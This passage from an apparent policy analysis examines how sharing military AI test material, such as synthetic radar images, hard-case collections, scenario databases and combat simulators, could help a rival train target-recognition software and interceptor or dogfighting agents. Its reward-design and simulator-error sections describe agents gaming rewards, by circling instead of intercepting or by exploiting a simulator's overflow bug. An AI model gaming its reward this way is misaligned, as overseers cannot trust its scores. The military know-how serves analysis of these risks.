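The 88 percent may also be too high, because the French researchers had worked with MSTAR's public test images for years. They report similar results from a trial with other targets and another radar, in which the people who trained the networks had never seen the test images. But they give no scores for that trial, and most of the team works for Scalian, which developed both simulators, so an independent replication would be more convincing.

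In many of the remaining errors, the networks confused similar vehicles. In the 2025 experiment, the networks mistook 20 percent of the T-72 images for the T-62, an older tank of about the same size. If the two tanks count as one type, overall accuracy rises from 88 to 92 percent. B's difficulty with buses and launchers may also come from their similarity, but none of these experiments included a bus.

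### What a few real images add

In 2025, Camus and colleagues concluded that real measurements seemed more useful for adjusting a simulator and checking the finished network than for training it. This affects A's decision about a small test set. Fifty real pictures of a launcher add little to a collection of 2,160 computed ones if each picture counts equally, but B could use them to check whether its computed launcher looks right.

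Without real images, B would have trouble finding out how well its networks perform on them. In the 2022 experiment, the networks that scored 20 percent on real images had trained normally, with no sign of the problem. With fifty real images, B could measure the error, correct its 3D model and choose the training method that works best. A can't assume that a test set is harmless just because it is too small to train on.

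Real images of other vehicles are a poor substitute. Some researchers have trained programs to make computed images look real, with accuracy of almost 95 percent. According to Camus and colleagues, this works only for vehicle types included in the real training images. B therefore could not use real images of tanks to make its computed images of A's launchers more realistic.

Another approach is to train a network on computed images and then adjust it with real ones. Raeker, Hill and colleagues (2023) explored this for radar recognition in *Improving SAR ATR using synthetic data via transfer learning*. This approach would also make a small set of real launcher pictures more valuable to B than one would expect from its size.

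### Whose equipment the entries describe

An entry helps B less if B could already make a good model without it. *Soft Segmented Randomization* notes that developers can reconstruct foreign vehicles from photographs, drawings and video. For a tank that armies have paraded for fifty years, an official entry may only improve on a model that anyone can download. That improvement helped a great deal with the training methods of 2021 and probably helps less with those of 2026. If A has always kept a launcher under cover, B has almost nothing to start from, and A's entry could supply nearly everything B needs to model it.

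#### The sharer's own equipment

Entries on A's own launchers are the most useful for correcting B's mistakes about those launchers, and A bears most of the risk. An accurate 3D model would let B prepare for sensors and angles that A never considered.

The United States has published some data of this kind. Five of SAMPLE's ten vehicles are American, including the M1 Abrams tank and the M2 Bradley fighting vehicle. The public images show each vehicle only from directions between 10 and 80 degrees, about a fifth of the full circle. The complete dataset is available only to US government agencies and their contractors.

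The ATRNet-STAR experiments showed that leaving out most viewing directions gives some protection against training directly on the published images. But a developer with a 3D model of the Abrams can simulate images from the missing directions and use the published ones to check the model.

#### The recipient's equipment

A could also give B entries on B's own vehicles. B would gain little from them as training data, because it can measure its own launchers at any time. But B might use them to check whether A's software is likely to mistake B's ordinary lorries for launchers, which both sides would want to prevent.

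A again bears most of the risk, both to its intelligence and to its own recognition software. B would learn from the entries how much A knows about B's vehicles, and perhaps which sensors recorded them and from where. B could then change the features A relies on to recognize them. *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (2024) describes how researchers can look for weaknesses in recognition software using only computed images, so B might not need A's measurements to look for weaknesses in A's software.

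#### A third state's equipment

MSTAR's T-72 images fall into this category for most readers, since many armies besides Russia's have used the tank. If A gives B entries on a third state's vehicles, B may become better at recognising them in a war with that state. A and B might find such an exchange easy to agree on because neither puts its own forces at risk. The third state bears the military risk, possibly without having been consulted.

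The exchange is harder for A to accept if the third state is an ally. The 2013 directive requires American programme managers to address their need for allied and coalition data, and an ally that supplied its signatures for joint operations would hardly expect A to pass them to a rival. The ally's signatures would also do little to solve the original problem unless its launchers resemble A's.

### How entries age

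A library entry describes equipment as it was when somebody measured or modelled it. But crews add fuel drums and side armour, and factories change parts between production runs. These changes can noticeably alter a vehicle's radar echo even when it looks almost the same in a photograph. When Camus and colleagues added modified tanks and infantry vehicles to SAMPLE's test and stopped aligning the images, methods that had scored up to 95 percent fell to 66 percent. Because they made both changes at once, the result doesn't show how much of the drop came from the modified vehicles.

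Later results suggest that modifications to a vehicle hurt recognition of some types more than others. The MSTAR test contains three versions each of the T-72 and the BMP-2 infantry vehicle, while the French researchers had one 3D model of each. In 2025 their networks recognised about 90 percent or more of the BMP-2 images but only 76 percent of the T-72 images, and they mistook most of the remaining T-72s for T-62s. A modification may matter most when the vehicle already looks like another type.

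*SAMPLE with a side of MSTAR* (Lewis, Ashby and Zelnio, 2023) extends the American dataset so that researchers can test this. It adds modified versions of the dataset's vehicles, as well as vehicles that the software has never learned and should not mistake for a known target.

Radio entries can become outdated even faster, because operators can change some transmitters' pulses through software. The Department of Defense calls its work on such data "electronic warfare integrated reprogramming" and requires each weapons programme to plan for the mission data it will need throughout the system's life.

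A 3D model usually stays useful longer than a set of measured images. If B sees a photograph of a refitted launcher, it can edit the model and compute new images the same day. In 2026, Camus and colleagues planned similar edits to their models, turning the turrets and adding or removing fuel tanks. B can't edit measured radar images this way with much confidence, because a new part changes how the waves bounce off the parts around it.

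A might therefore prefer to share measured images and count on its next refit to make them less useful. But the refit could also undo the safety benefit, since B's software might again confuse the altered launchers with buses. To keep the buses safe, A would have to send new images after each refit, and those would show B what had changed.

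## Collections of rare and difficult cases

A could send B far less than a full test set, such as a few hundred pictures of buses that recognition software tends to mistake for launchers. Even a state that already has 100,000 pictures could benefit, because a model can learn far more from pictures it gets wrong than from random ones. The learning curve could understate this benefit because it weights every image equally.

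### How testers find the cases

Some cases come from failures in the field. Siddartha Khastgir leads work on testing automated vehicles at the University of Warwick. He told James in an interview (*Safety Pool Scenario Database explained*, 2023) that his group searches accident databases, insurance claims and recorded drives for patterns that lead to crashes or near misses. An army could similarly keep every picture in which an operator had to correct the software.

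Experts can also study how a system works and predict where it will fail. If the software looks for long, boxy shapes, they might guess that it will have trouble with a bus parked between two lorries.

A computer can also search for difficult cases by varying a simulated scene, for instance by moving the sun or turning the bus, and keeping the versions in which the software's label changes from "bus" to "launcher". *My Precious Crash Data* (Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which researchers generated dangerous traffic situations in simulation and improved driving software by retraining it on them. It also cites a study in which the average recall of object detectors trained on too few unusual road scenes dropped to 12.8 percent.

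This kind of search finds the weak points of the software the tester runs. A doesn't have B's software, so it would have to search with its own and hope that B's fails on the same pictures.

### Why a mistake teaches more than a random picture

With the usual objective function for recognition software, the correction that a picture produces during training is roughly proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the right answer. If B's software assigns a probability of 99 percent to "bus" for a picture of a bus, 1 − p is 0.01. If it assigns only 10 percent, 1 − p is 0.9, and the correction is about ninety times as large.

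Most random pictures are easy. B's software wrongly flags 1 percent of buses, so B would have to label about 10,000 random bus pictures to find 100 mistakes. If A's collection consists of 100 pictures that B's software gets wrong, B gets the same number of mistakes from a hundredth as many pictures.

Hard pictures are not always the best ones to train on. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) studied data pruning, in which a developer discards part of a training set and trains on the rest. They first analysed the mathematics of a simple classifier that separates two classes with a straight boundary. The developer trains a rough version of the classifier, ranks all the examples by their distance from its boundary, and trains a new classifier on only the closest, which are the hardest to classify.

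With a large collection, keeping the hardest examples gave a lower error than keeping the same number at random. With a small collection, it gave a higher error, and keeping the easiest examples worked better. Sorscher and colleagues explain that a model can learn roughly where the boundary between categories lies from easy examples, but needs hard ones to learn its exact course. A model trained on little data may mistake the oddities of a few hard examples for the general rule. The researchers also found this reversal when they trained a real image-recognition network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs.

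In the theory, error falls much faster with well-chosen examples than with random ones. For the simple classifier, ten times as many random examples reduce the error to about a tenth. If the developer chooses from a growing collection and discards a growing share of it, the error falls at least exponentially with the number of examples kept.

The experiments on large networks gave smaller but still useful gains:

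- A network that had already trained on a large photo collection needed only 10 percent of CIFAR-10 to match or beat the score it reached after further training on all of it.
- Networks that trained from scratch on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, could do without about 20 percent of the pictures. Most of the published methods for ranking pictures by difficulty worked poorly on a collection of this size.

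The first result is closer to B's position, since B would be adjusting software that already works fairly well.

Hard cases may therefore be worth most to a rival that already has plenty of data, whereas the learning curve suggests that ordinary images help most when data is scarce. A state with 100,000 pictures has probably taught its software the easy cases, so a few hundred difficult ones could fill the gaps. A state with only a few hundred pictures may gain less from them, or even lose accuracy. None of these experiments tested this directly, because the researchers selected pictures from a collection they already had rather than adding difficult ones from another source.

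How much B gains also depends on whether the same pictures are hard for both states' software. Sorscher and colleagues modelled a similar problem by ranking examples with a boundary tilted away from the true one. With a very large collection, discarding more examples brought no further improvement beyond 76 percent at a tilt of 10 degrees, and beyond 54 percent at 20 degrees. These figures apply only to the simple classifier, but they suggest that cases chosen with A's software would be less useful to B the more the two systems differ.

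Later work supports the switch between easy and hard examples but is less optimistic about how much data a developer can discard. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods that rank examples by score are generally unsuitable for keeping 30 percent of the data or less, and so can't deliver the very fast improvement the theory predicted. *Hard Way, The Only Way* (2026) proves that, in a simplified mathematical setting, keeping hard examples is essentially the best rule when there are many examples relative to the number of input values, and keeping easy ones is best when there are few.

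*Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, a 2025 paper on the theory of data curation, adds the possibility that some labels are wrong. It finds conditions under which training on a small selected set works better than training on the full one, and confirms its predictions on ImageNet. Wrong labels matter especially for A and B, because a mislabelled picture can look like a difficult one. If A sends a picture labelled "bus" and B's software classifies it as a launcher, the picture could be a valuable difficult case, or A could have mislabelled it deliberately. B's analysts could check the picture, but at low resolution they might not be able to tell either.

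### Inoculation by fine-tuning

A set of hard cases can show that a system fails without showing why. To find the cause, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) proposed in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* to train the model a little further on a few examples from the set it failed, then test it on other examples from that set and on its original test.

They distinguished three outcomes:

- The model now passes both tests. Its original training data probably lacked examples of this kind.
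- Neither score changes. The model itself probably can't handle the problem.
- The score on the original test falls, whether or not the model does better on the hard cases. The two sets probably conflict in some way.

They tried this on small language models. Five of the sets came from a task in which the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The sixth, Adversarial SQuAD, contains questions about passages of text.

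| Hard cases | What makes them hard | After training on a few examples |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the second sentence | 100 examples closed over 90% of the gap |
| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the second sentence | 100 examples closed over 90% of the gap |
| Spelling errors | Misspelt words | Little change |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" added five times to the first sentence | Little change |
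| Numerical reasoning | Quantities to compare | 100 examples closed the whole gap, but the original score fell substantially |
| Adversarial SQuAD | A misleading sentence at the end of the passage | 400 examples closed over 60% of the gap, but the original score fell 7% |

The gap is the difference between the model's original score and its score on the hard cases before the extra training. The figures are for one model per task, though a second model showed similar trends. For word overlap and negation, the 100 examples amounted to less than 0.03 percent of the original training data. The better model scored only 2.5 percent lower on the length-mismatch set than on the original test.

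If the same pattern holds for pictures, A can't assume that a small collection is harmless. Suppose B's training data contain no buses with snow on the roof. A hundred pictures of such buses might be enough to stop B's software from flagging them as launchers. If a bus and a launcher look identical at the resolution of B's satellites, no number of pictures would help, and A would reveal little by sending them.

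A collection of misidentified buses could also make B's software worse. Liu, Schwartz and Smith warn that if nearly all the examples have the same label, the model may learn to give that answer. B's software might then label more objects as buses and miss real launchers. Sorscher and colleagues saw a related problem in data pruning, where every ranking method they tried made the categories more uneven in size and lowered accuracy until they corrected the balance. B could avoid this by mixing A's buses with pictures of launchers, but it would need to have those pictures already.

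### Repairing the cases but not the weakness

A model can learn to pass a set of hard cases without learning the skill the set is meant to test. Liu, Schwartz and Smith doubt that one model learned any arithmetic from a hundred examples that seemed to teach it numerical reasoning. In 35 percent of the examples, the second sentence contained "more than" or "less than", and 95 percent of those had the same correct answer. Three simple rules were enough to score over 80 percent.

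Adversarial SQuAD has a similar flaw. The misleading sentence always comes last, so a model can succeed by ignoring the last sentence of every passage. It would then lose useful information in ordinary passages, which may explain the drop in the original score.

The problem persisted in a larger language model. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) examines models that judge whether a statement follows from a table. After further training on 100 to 300 altered examples, the models did better on difficult altered examples and worse on the original test sets. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) explicitly uses hard sets as a treatment as well as a test. It also discusses the concern that models learn the quirks of the set.

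B's software could do the same with buses. If A took all its difficult pictures at one depot, the software might learn that long vehicles on that depot's concrete are buses. It would then pass A's test but still mistake a bus on a country road for a launcher. B might trust the software more as a result, which would put both states in greater danger than if A had sent nothing.

Training on the cases also spoils them as a test. A could send half and keep the rest, as Liu, Schwartz and Smith did when they divided each set into training and test parts. Testing on the other half would reveal whether B's software had merely memorised individual pictures, but it wouldn't reveal that the software recognises the depot, because the depot is in both halves. A would need new cases from other places, and if it shared those, B could train on them too.

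### Describing a case without sending the picture

A can also describe a difficult case and leave B to make the pictures. Engineers who test automated vehicles have standard terms for how much such a description contains. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, define three levels:

- A functional scenario describes a situation in words. In their example, a car drives behind a truck round a motorway bend, both in the right-hand lane.
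- A logical scenario describes it with parameters and gives each a range of values. Here they would include the width of the lanes, the radius of the curve and the positions of the vehicles. The description can also say how likely each value is, and can set conditions, such as the truck being ahead of the car.
- A concrete scenario gives one exact value for every parameter.

A concrete scenario becomes a test case when the tester adds the system's expected behaviour and the test equipment. For recognition software, the expected behaviour is the correct answer, which is also the label a developer needs for training.

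The bus problem might look like this at the three levels:

| Level | Description | What B must add |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | "From above, in winter, the software mistakes a city bus parked between two lorries for a launcher with its escort." | Values for every detail, then real photographs or a simulator with 3D models of the vehicles |
| Logical | Bus 10–18 m long; 0.5–2 m of ground per pixel; camera 60–90° below horizontal; sun 5–30° high; snow on 0–100% of the roof; lorries 10–50 m away | A choice of values, a simulator and 3D models |
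| Concrete | Bus 12 m long; 1 m per pixel; camera 80° below horizontal; sun 12° high; snow on 60% of the roof; lorries 20 m away | A simulator and 3D models |

B would have little trouble with any of these, since buses and lorries are civilian vehicles that it can photograph or model itself. If B already has plenty of bus pictures, the one-sentence functional scenario may be enough, because B would know from it where to look.

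A less detailed scenario can produce more training data. The concrete scenario in the table describes one scene. If B tries five values for each of the six parameters in the logical scenario, it gets 5⁶ = 15,625 scenes, all of which the simulator can label automatically. B could also vary the values in a concrete scenario, but without A's ranges it would have to guess which changes matter. An enemy could also use those ranges, like any list of failures, to learn how to fool the system that A tested.

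The compiler of such a collection usually starts with a recording of a real failure and has to decide how much detail to remove. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) explains how engineers find concrete scenarios in recorded drives and group them under logical ones. The compiler could go further and describe the logical scenario in words, which would withhold the image, the sensor's properties and the location.

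Descriptions work less well when B's software fails because it wasn't trained on A's launchers. A one-sentence description would give B almost nothing to train on, and a concrete scenario would need to specify the launcher's shape and materials to be useful, much like an entry in a signature library.

### How competing car makers exchange cases

Car makers have a similar conflict between safety and competitive advantage. Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed twelve employees of self-driving car companies who work with records of crashes and near-crashes. The interviewees regarded safety knowledge as a competitive edge for their companies. The datasets take a lot of work to prepare and can reveal how a company improves its software, so sharing them is difficult even inside a company. Sandhaus and colleagues suggest a shared virtual platform that would describe dangerous road situations without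 exposing the software companies use to handle them.

Safety Pool, a database that the University of Warwick and the company Deepen AI launched in 2021, already works somewhat like this. By early 2023 it had more than 250,000 scenarios and 500 registered organisations, according to James. Warwick's researchers generate scenarios with their own methods, so the total doesn't measure how much car makers have shared.

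New members can use only the public section. They need credits to get scenarios from the restricted section, and they earn credits by contributing their own scenarios. Safety Pool awards more credits for valid scenarios that differ from those it already has. No organisation can buy access with money. Members can also keep private libraries or share a library with chosen partners. The database uses a language with two levels of detail because regulators want readable text and developers want files that a simulator can run.

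The University of Warwick's *China welcomes world's largest scenario database for autonomous vehicle safety* (2021) announced that a subsidiary of the China Automotive Technology and Research Center, the country's main research body for the car industry, had joined Safety Pool and would help add Chinese road situations. British public funds had paid for part of the database's development.

The credits determine who receives a scenario but don't restrict how the recipient uses it. Safety Pool's supporters want developers to learn from one another's cases, and a World Economic Forum official praised the Chinese partnership for that reason. A and B could copy the credit system to ensure that each contributes. But the system awards the most credits for cases that nobody else has submitted, and those are likely to add the most training value.

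## Test simulators used as reinforcement-learning environments

A written scenario becomes a test only when somebody runs it in a simulator, so A might offer B a simulator as well. Suppose B is building uncrewed interceptors, and A fears that they will attack airliners that stray near the border. A's simulator would let B check how the interceptors behave around airliners before flying them. But B could also use it to train the interceptors' software repeatedly until it became better at catching A's military aircraft.

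### From test simulator to training environment

An agent is a program that learns by reinforcement. The state is a complete description of one moment, such as every aircraft's position, speed and remaining fuel. The transition is the rule that produces the next state from the current state and the agent's action.

A test simulator already contains almost everything an agent needs:

| Part of the simulator | What it works out | Its role in reinforcement learning |
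|---|---|---|
| Motion model | How aircraft and missiles move | Transition |
| Sensor model | What a radar or camera would detect | Observation, the part of the state that the agent can see |
| Opponent and threat models | How enemy aircraft manoeuvre, how far enemy missiles reach | Also the transition |
| Scenario generator | Where everything is at the start, the weather, other traffic | Starting state of each run |
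| Scoring rule | How well the system did | Reward |

The opponent is part of the environment's transition function because, for the agent, an enemy's turn is another change in the state. The agent's actions are the control inputs of the system under test.

B would still have to add a few things before an agent could learn much:

- A programming interface lets the agent's software run the simulator without a person at the keyboard. Many developers use a free standard called Gymnasium. *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (2024) applies it to a combat simulation and lists four main functions, which create the environment, reset it, carry out an action and draw the scene.
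- Fast resets start a new run almost at once. A test team can spend an hour setting up each run, but an agent may need millions of them.
- Parallel copies gather experience faster. *A Reference Architecture of Reinforcement Learning Frameworks* (2026) describes environments that consist of many copies of a simulation running side by side.
- A finer reward than pass or fail tells the agent which of its failures came closest to success.

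Adding an interface for AI seems to be the easy part of turning a military simulator into a reinforcement-learning environment. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021) describes how researchers added one to OpSim, a military simulator not designed for AI, and trained an agent to command one side in a land battle. Over 100 simulated battles, the agent's side suffered about 0.4 casualties on average, compared with about 4 under a commander that followed rules written by experts. Enemy casualties rose from 5.4 to 8.4. The agent was tested in the same simulator it had trained in, so these results don't show that it would command real forces better than the rule-based commander.

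Making a simulator faster can be harder. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory built its conflict simulator JCATS to run in real time, with a person controlling the forces on a screen. Abmarl's *AI-Enabled Conflict Simulation* describes how a team connected JCATS to a learning program and used a simpler simulation to find a good starting point quickly. The project generated 136 million training steps, which would take a single copy running in real time more than four years at one step a second.

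### Turning a scoring sheet into a reward

In A's hypothetical test, an interceptor starts 10 kilometres from an intruder and has 120 seconds to reach it. An airliner is crossing the same area. The scoring sheet has three lines:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Comes within 100 metres of the intruder | +60, and the run ends |
| Comes within 2 kilometres of the airliner | −100, and the run ends |
| Burns fuel | −1 for each 5 percent of the tank |

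B could use this sheet unchanged as a reward. An interceptor that reached the intruder using 40 percent of its fuel would earn 60 − 8 = 52 points.

But an untrained agent moves the controls more or less at random and will almost never come within 100 metres of the intruder, so engineers call this kind of reward sparse. Suppose one run ends 3 kilometres from the intruder, another ends 15 kilometres away, and both use all the fuel. Both score −20, so training does not favour the first.

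B can fix that with a bonus of one point for each kilometre by which the interceptor closes the distance. If d(t) is the distance in kilometres at step t, the bonus for that step is

d(t) − d(t+1)

When B adds up the bonuses for a whole run, the distances in between cancel, leaving the starting distance minus the final one. The closer run now earns 10 − 3 = 7 extra points and scores −13. The other run earns 10 − 15 = −5 and scores −25. Every successful run that ends at 100 metres gets the same 9.9 extra points, so the bonus doesn't favour one way of succeeding over another.

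A poorly chosen bonus can teach the agent the wrong behaviour. Suppose B gives a point for every second the interceptor spends within one kilometre of the intruder, and a full tank lasts 120 seconds. An interceptor that arrives after 40 seconds and circles until its fuel runs out earns 80 points for time and loses 20 for fuel, a total of 60. If it instead completes the intercept five seconds after arriving, it earns 5 points for time and 60 for the intercept, and loses 7.5 for fuel. That total is only 57.5, so the agent would learn to circle rather than intercept.

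Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) warn in the RAND study *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning* that reward functions can drastically change an agent's behaviour, often in unexpected ways.

For A, the airliner line is the more worrying one on the sheet. If B changes only that value, from −100 to 0, A's safety test becomes a training environment for interception. Software for such changes already exists. *Sim-Env* (2021) presents a library that builds training environments from an existing simulation and lets researchers change the reward without changing the simulation.

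### AlphaDogfight

DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials of 2019 and 2020 used one simulator from the start to both train and test agents. Eight teams, from a university institute to Lockheed Martin, built agents to fly a simulated F-16 in close combat. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the arena that the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built for the competition. It used the open-source flight model JSBSim, to which the laboratory added an interface modelled on OpenAI Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium. The simulation ran much faster than real time.

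The laboratory also supplied opponents for the teams to train against. The simplest flew straight and level, like a cruise missile. Another chose from a script of standard responses. The best opponents learned through self-play, in which an agent fights stored copies of its earlier versions. Whenever the newest version won often enough, the program stored a copy of it too.

The simulator gave a true score only at the end of a fight, so the laboratory faced the same sparse reward as B. It used curriculum learning, which starts with an easier version of the task and makes it harder each time the agent reaches the required share of wins. DeMay and colleagues preferred this to extra rewards like the distance bonus because they say such rewards can encourage unintended behaviour and stop an agent from finding the best solution.

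After four months, the leading agents were flying something like basic fighter manoeuvres. In the August 2020 final, Heron Systems, a small company, beat Lockheed Martin by 16 kills to 4. Heron's agent then beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course in all five fights.

Press reports at the time said the winner trained on four billion dogfights, equal to about 12 years of combat experience. Either figure is far more practice than any human pilot gets, but the two are inconsistent, because 12 years would leave less than a tenth of a second for each fight. Four billion simulation steps at ten steps a second would take about 12.7 years, so the reports probably confused steps with fights.

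The fights were also far from realistic. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that each aircraft had only a forward-facing gun, and DeMay and colleagues add that the agents had perfect information about the state of the fight. In effect, the simulator had no missiles or sensor model, yet agents trained in it beat an expert under its rules. But Heron's agent won mainly through very accurate gun attacks from the front, which might not work as well with the uncertain positions a real radar gives.

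Learned agents have since flown the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 that the Air Force modified to fly under experimental software. DARPA announced in 2024 that the aircraft had fought practice dogfights against a crewed F-16 in 2023, with safety pilots aboard. *Training Environment for High Performance* (2025) describes preparation for such flights as slow. Teams test the software in simulation, then connect it to the aircraft's hardware, and then fly.

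Training can be much quicker than testing. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* describes an agent that learned to evade missiles in the X-62A's flight envelope. Students at the Air Force Test Pilot School helped shape its training, which took hours and used billions of simulated missions. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't show how well the agent would do against a real missile.

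### The Joint Simulation Environment and AFSIM

The Pentagon built the Joint Simulation Environment to finish testing the F-35, and it has since become a training facility for people. It was due in 2017, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Military Training Nears Leap In Simulation Capability*. Pilots flew the last of its 64 test missions in September 2023, and the Air Force's operational test centre, AFOTEC, then completed its accreditation.

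NAVAIR, the Navy's aviation command, reports that hundreds of pilots a year now visit the Navy's site. They also use it to develop tactics for flying with uncrewed aircraft. Naval Aviation News (2026) lists three more aircraft types that the Navy planned to add this fiscal year, and NTSA's *Training and Simulation* (2025) describes work on lighter versions of the simulator. None of this needed a reward function, because pilots can review their own mistakes.

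There is no clear public evidence that anyone has trained an AI agent in the Joint Simulation Environment. Its pilots sit in replica cockpits and fly in real time, so an agent would need a faster version without the cockpits. The threat models in such a version would be unusually good training material. GovCIO Media's *Joint Navy-Air Force Simulator Expanding Digital Fighter Jet Training* reports that the simulator's behaviour has to be "statistically indistinguishable" from the real world.

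AFSIM, the Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration and Modeling, has been used as a reinforcement-learning environment. It is a standard Pentagon tool for simulating combat, and analysts use it to compare weapons and plan missions. Eglin Air Force Base's *AI agents pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie* reports that the agents that flew the XQ-58A, an uncrewed jet, matured through "millions of hours" of AFSIM simulation. The agents also flew ten times on the X-62A. King's *AI-enabled air vehicle accomplishes tactical testing* reports that they learned through deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network using rewards. In August 2023 they flew the real XQ-58A against simulated opponents with simulated weapons.

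Zhang and colleagues had connected AFSIM to learning software by 2020. Their agents planned simplified attacks on air defences and learned to cooperate, with strike aircraft exploiting the effects of jammers or decoys on a missile site. Zhang and colleagues also explain that simulators matter so much for this work because air forces have flown very few real missions against air defences compared with the amount of data that machine learning needs. Almost all of those missions also succeeded. B can't collect data from thousands of real air battles the way it can photograph more buses.

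AFSIM can also supply data for supervised learning. *Simulation for Artificial Intelligence Modeling and Assessment* describes how the Southwest Research Institute used AFSIM to generate enough data to train neural networks that help people make decisions.

The Air Force now wants to use AFSIM more widely. DefenseScoop (2025) reported in November that the service was looking for AI wargaming tools that could work with it. The Department of the Air Force's *WarMatrix*, a set of slides about the resulting system, shows AFSIM determining the outcome of each engagement and lists reinforcement learning among the methods for generating plans. The system already has entries on 22,000 platforms, but automatic plan generation is still on its development roadmap.

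In January, the US Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, issued an AI strategy with seven priority projects. One of them, Ender's Foundry, is meant to speed up AI-enabled simulation and the feedback between simulation, development and operations. The public text doesn't mention AFSIM or reinforcement learning, but it lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" that slow down fielding. It also counts two decades of operational data as an advantage no other military can copy, so the department is unlikely to give a rival a realistic simulator.

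Testers will probably also produce more of this material. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a page from the Department of Defense's test office, lists greater reliance on simulation among the new methods for testing AI.

### A coding test that became a training environment

Research on language models includes a measured case of a test format becoming training material. The SWE-bench benchmark gives a model a real bug report and the program it concerns. The model changes the program, and automatic tests check whether the bug is gone. The program serves as the environment and the tests as the scoring rule.

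In December 2024, Pan, Wang and colleagues released SWE-Gym, a collection of 2,438 tasks in much the same format from other software projects. They let stronger models attempt the tasks, kept 491 successful attempts and trained a smaller model to imitate them. The smaller model then solved 20.6 percent of the problems in a checked version of SWE-bench, up from 7.0 percent. This was imitation rather than reinforcement learning, but the automatic tests served as a reward by identifying which attempts to imitate.

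By mid-2025 developers were applying reinforcement learning to such tasks directly. One team trained a model called DeepSWE on about 4,500 of them and reported that it solved 42 percent of the problems in the same benchmark. DeepSWE started from a newer model, so its higher score doesn't show that reinforcement learning works better than imitation.

SWE-Gym didn't need any of SWE-bench's problems. If A kept its scenarios secret and published only the design of its test, B could likewise write its own scenarios. This would be harder than building SWE-Gym, because public websites hold large numbers of bug reports with the program and the repair, while a military scenario needs models of aircraft, sensors and missiles that B may not have.

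### Errors in the simulator

Training an agent favours whatever behaviour earns reward, even if that behaviour exploits a mistake in the simulator. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects examples, including a 1990s experiment in which a search program had to find a way to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. The program applied a braking force too large for the simulator to store, so the simulator recorded the force as zero and gave a perfect score. In reality, that force would have destroyed the aircraft. The experiment used simulated evolution, but reinforcement learning can fail in the same way because it also searches for high scores.

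The same thing could happen with a missile model. Suppose a simulated missile always loses its target after a certain sharp turn. Agents that train against it will learn the turn. If the real missile has the same weakness, B has found a way to defeat A's air defences, but if it doesn't, the turn won't protect B's aircraft. B can't tell which is true from the simulator alone, and A could have planted the error. B would have to check the model against intelligence on the real missile, and the better that intelligence was, the less B would need A's model.

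Developers can reduce the sim-to-real gap by varying the simulation, as they do with synthetic radar images, or by moving an agent through increasingly realistic simulators. *Exploring reinforcement learning for incident response in autonomous military vehicles* (2024) took the second approach with a ground vehicle called THeMIS. The researchers first trained their agents in a very simple simulation, where 1,000 runs took one or two minutes with a basic learning method and about 23 minutes with a neural network. They then moved the agents to a slower, more realistic simulation of the vehicle, and finally to a real environment.

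A simulator is more useful to a rival that can also run flight tests. After millions of simulated hours, the XQ-58A agents still needed flights on another aircraft, trials with the jet's hardware and ground tests. A state without a suitable aircraft or a test range might train an agent that wins every simulated fight but have no way to find out whether it works in flight.

### What A could leave out

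A might try to keep the safety test and remove whatever would help B most in training. How well this works depends on how easily B can replace what was removed.

| Part left out | Could B replace it? | What the airliner test would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Motion model | Yes, for ordinary aircraft, with open-source software | Everything, until B supplied a model |
| Sensor model | Yes, with a model of its own sensors | Mistakes caused by poor detection |
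| Threat models | Only partly | Behaviour under attack |
| Scenario generator | Yes, but B might miss situations that A knows about | The unusual cases |
| Scoring rule | Easily | An agreed standard for passing |

An ordinary motion model adds little as training material, because anyone can download one. Greco (2026), in a thesis at the Polytechnic University of Milan, trained dogfighting agents first in simple simulations and then in JSBSim, the flight model used in AlphaDogfight. Detailed models of A's own aircraft would be more valuable, since B could use them to teach its interceptors what those aircraft can and can't do.

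Leaving out the scoring rule would protect almost nothing, since B could write another in an afternoon. It would also leave the two states with no common way to decide whether an interceptor had passed.

#### Limiting the speed

A could instead try to limit how fast the simulator runs, because in principle a slow simulator can support a serious test and still be nearly useless for training on the scale that Heron Systems needed. If each run lasts two minutes and a single copy runs in real time, B can complete 30,000 runs in about six weeks. If the interceptor never comes too close to the airliner in those runs, B can be about 95 percent confident that it would do so in fewer than one in 10,000 similar runs. The same copy would need more than 12 years to complete four billion training steps at ten a second.

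That protection is easily lost. If B can run a thousand copies of the simulator at once, the 12 years shrink to less than five days. Simple tasks also need much less practice, as the THeMIS agents showed, and 1,000 two-minute runs take only 33 hours on a single copy. B could also record how A's simulator behaves, build a faster imitation, and use the original only for a final check.

Researchers are already studying faster replacements for AFSIM. *Scalable Semantic Non-Markovian Simulation Proxy for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests whether agents trained in a simulation built from logical rules can match those trained in AFSIM. *Lattice Annotated Temporal (LAT) Logic for Non-Markovian Reasoning* (2025) found that AFSIM ran slower than even the video game StarCraft II when each side had 20 agents and the number of actions grew. Both papers used simple grid games, so a fast simulation of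 a full air battle would be much harder to build.

#### Leaving out the threat models

Threat models are the part of a simulator that A would most want to keep, and it can often separate them from the rest. The DSIAC (2026) agenda for a June meeting of American simulation users lists a talk by MSIC, the Pentagon's missile intelligence centre, on models of surface-to-air missiles. Other organisations gave the talks on AFSIM, a simulation framework that an analyst can run with invented missiles in place of the real ones.

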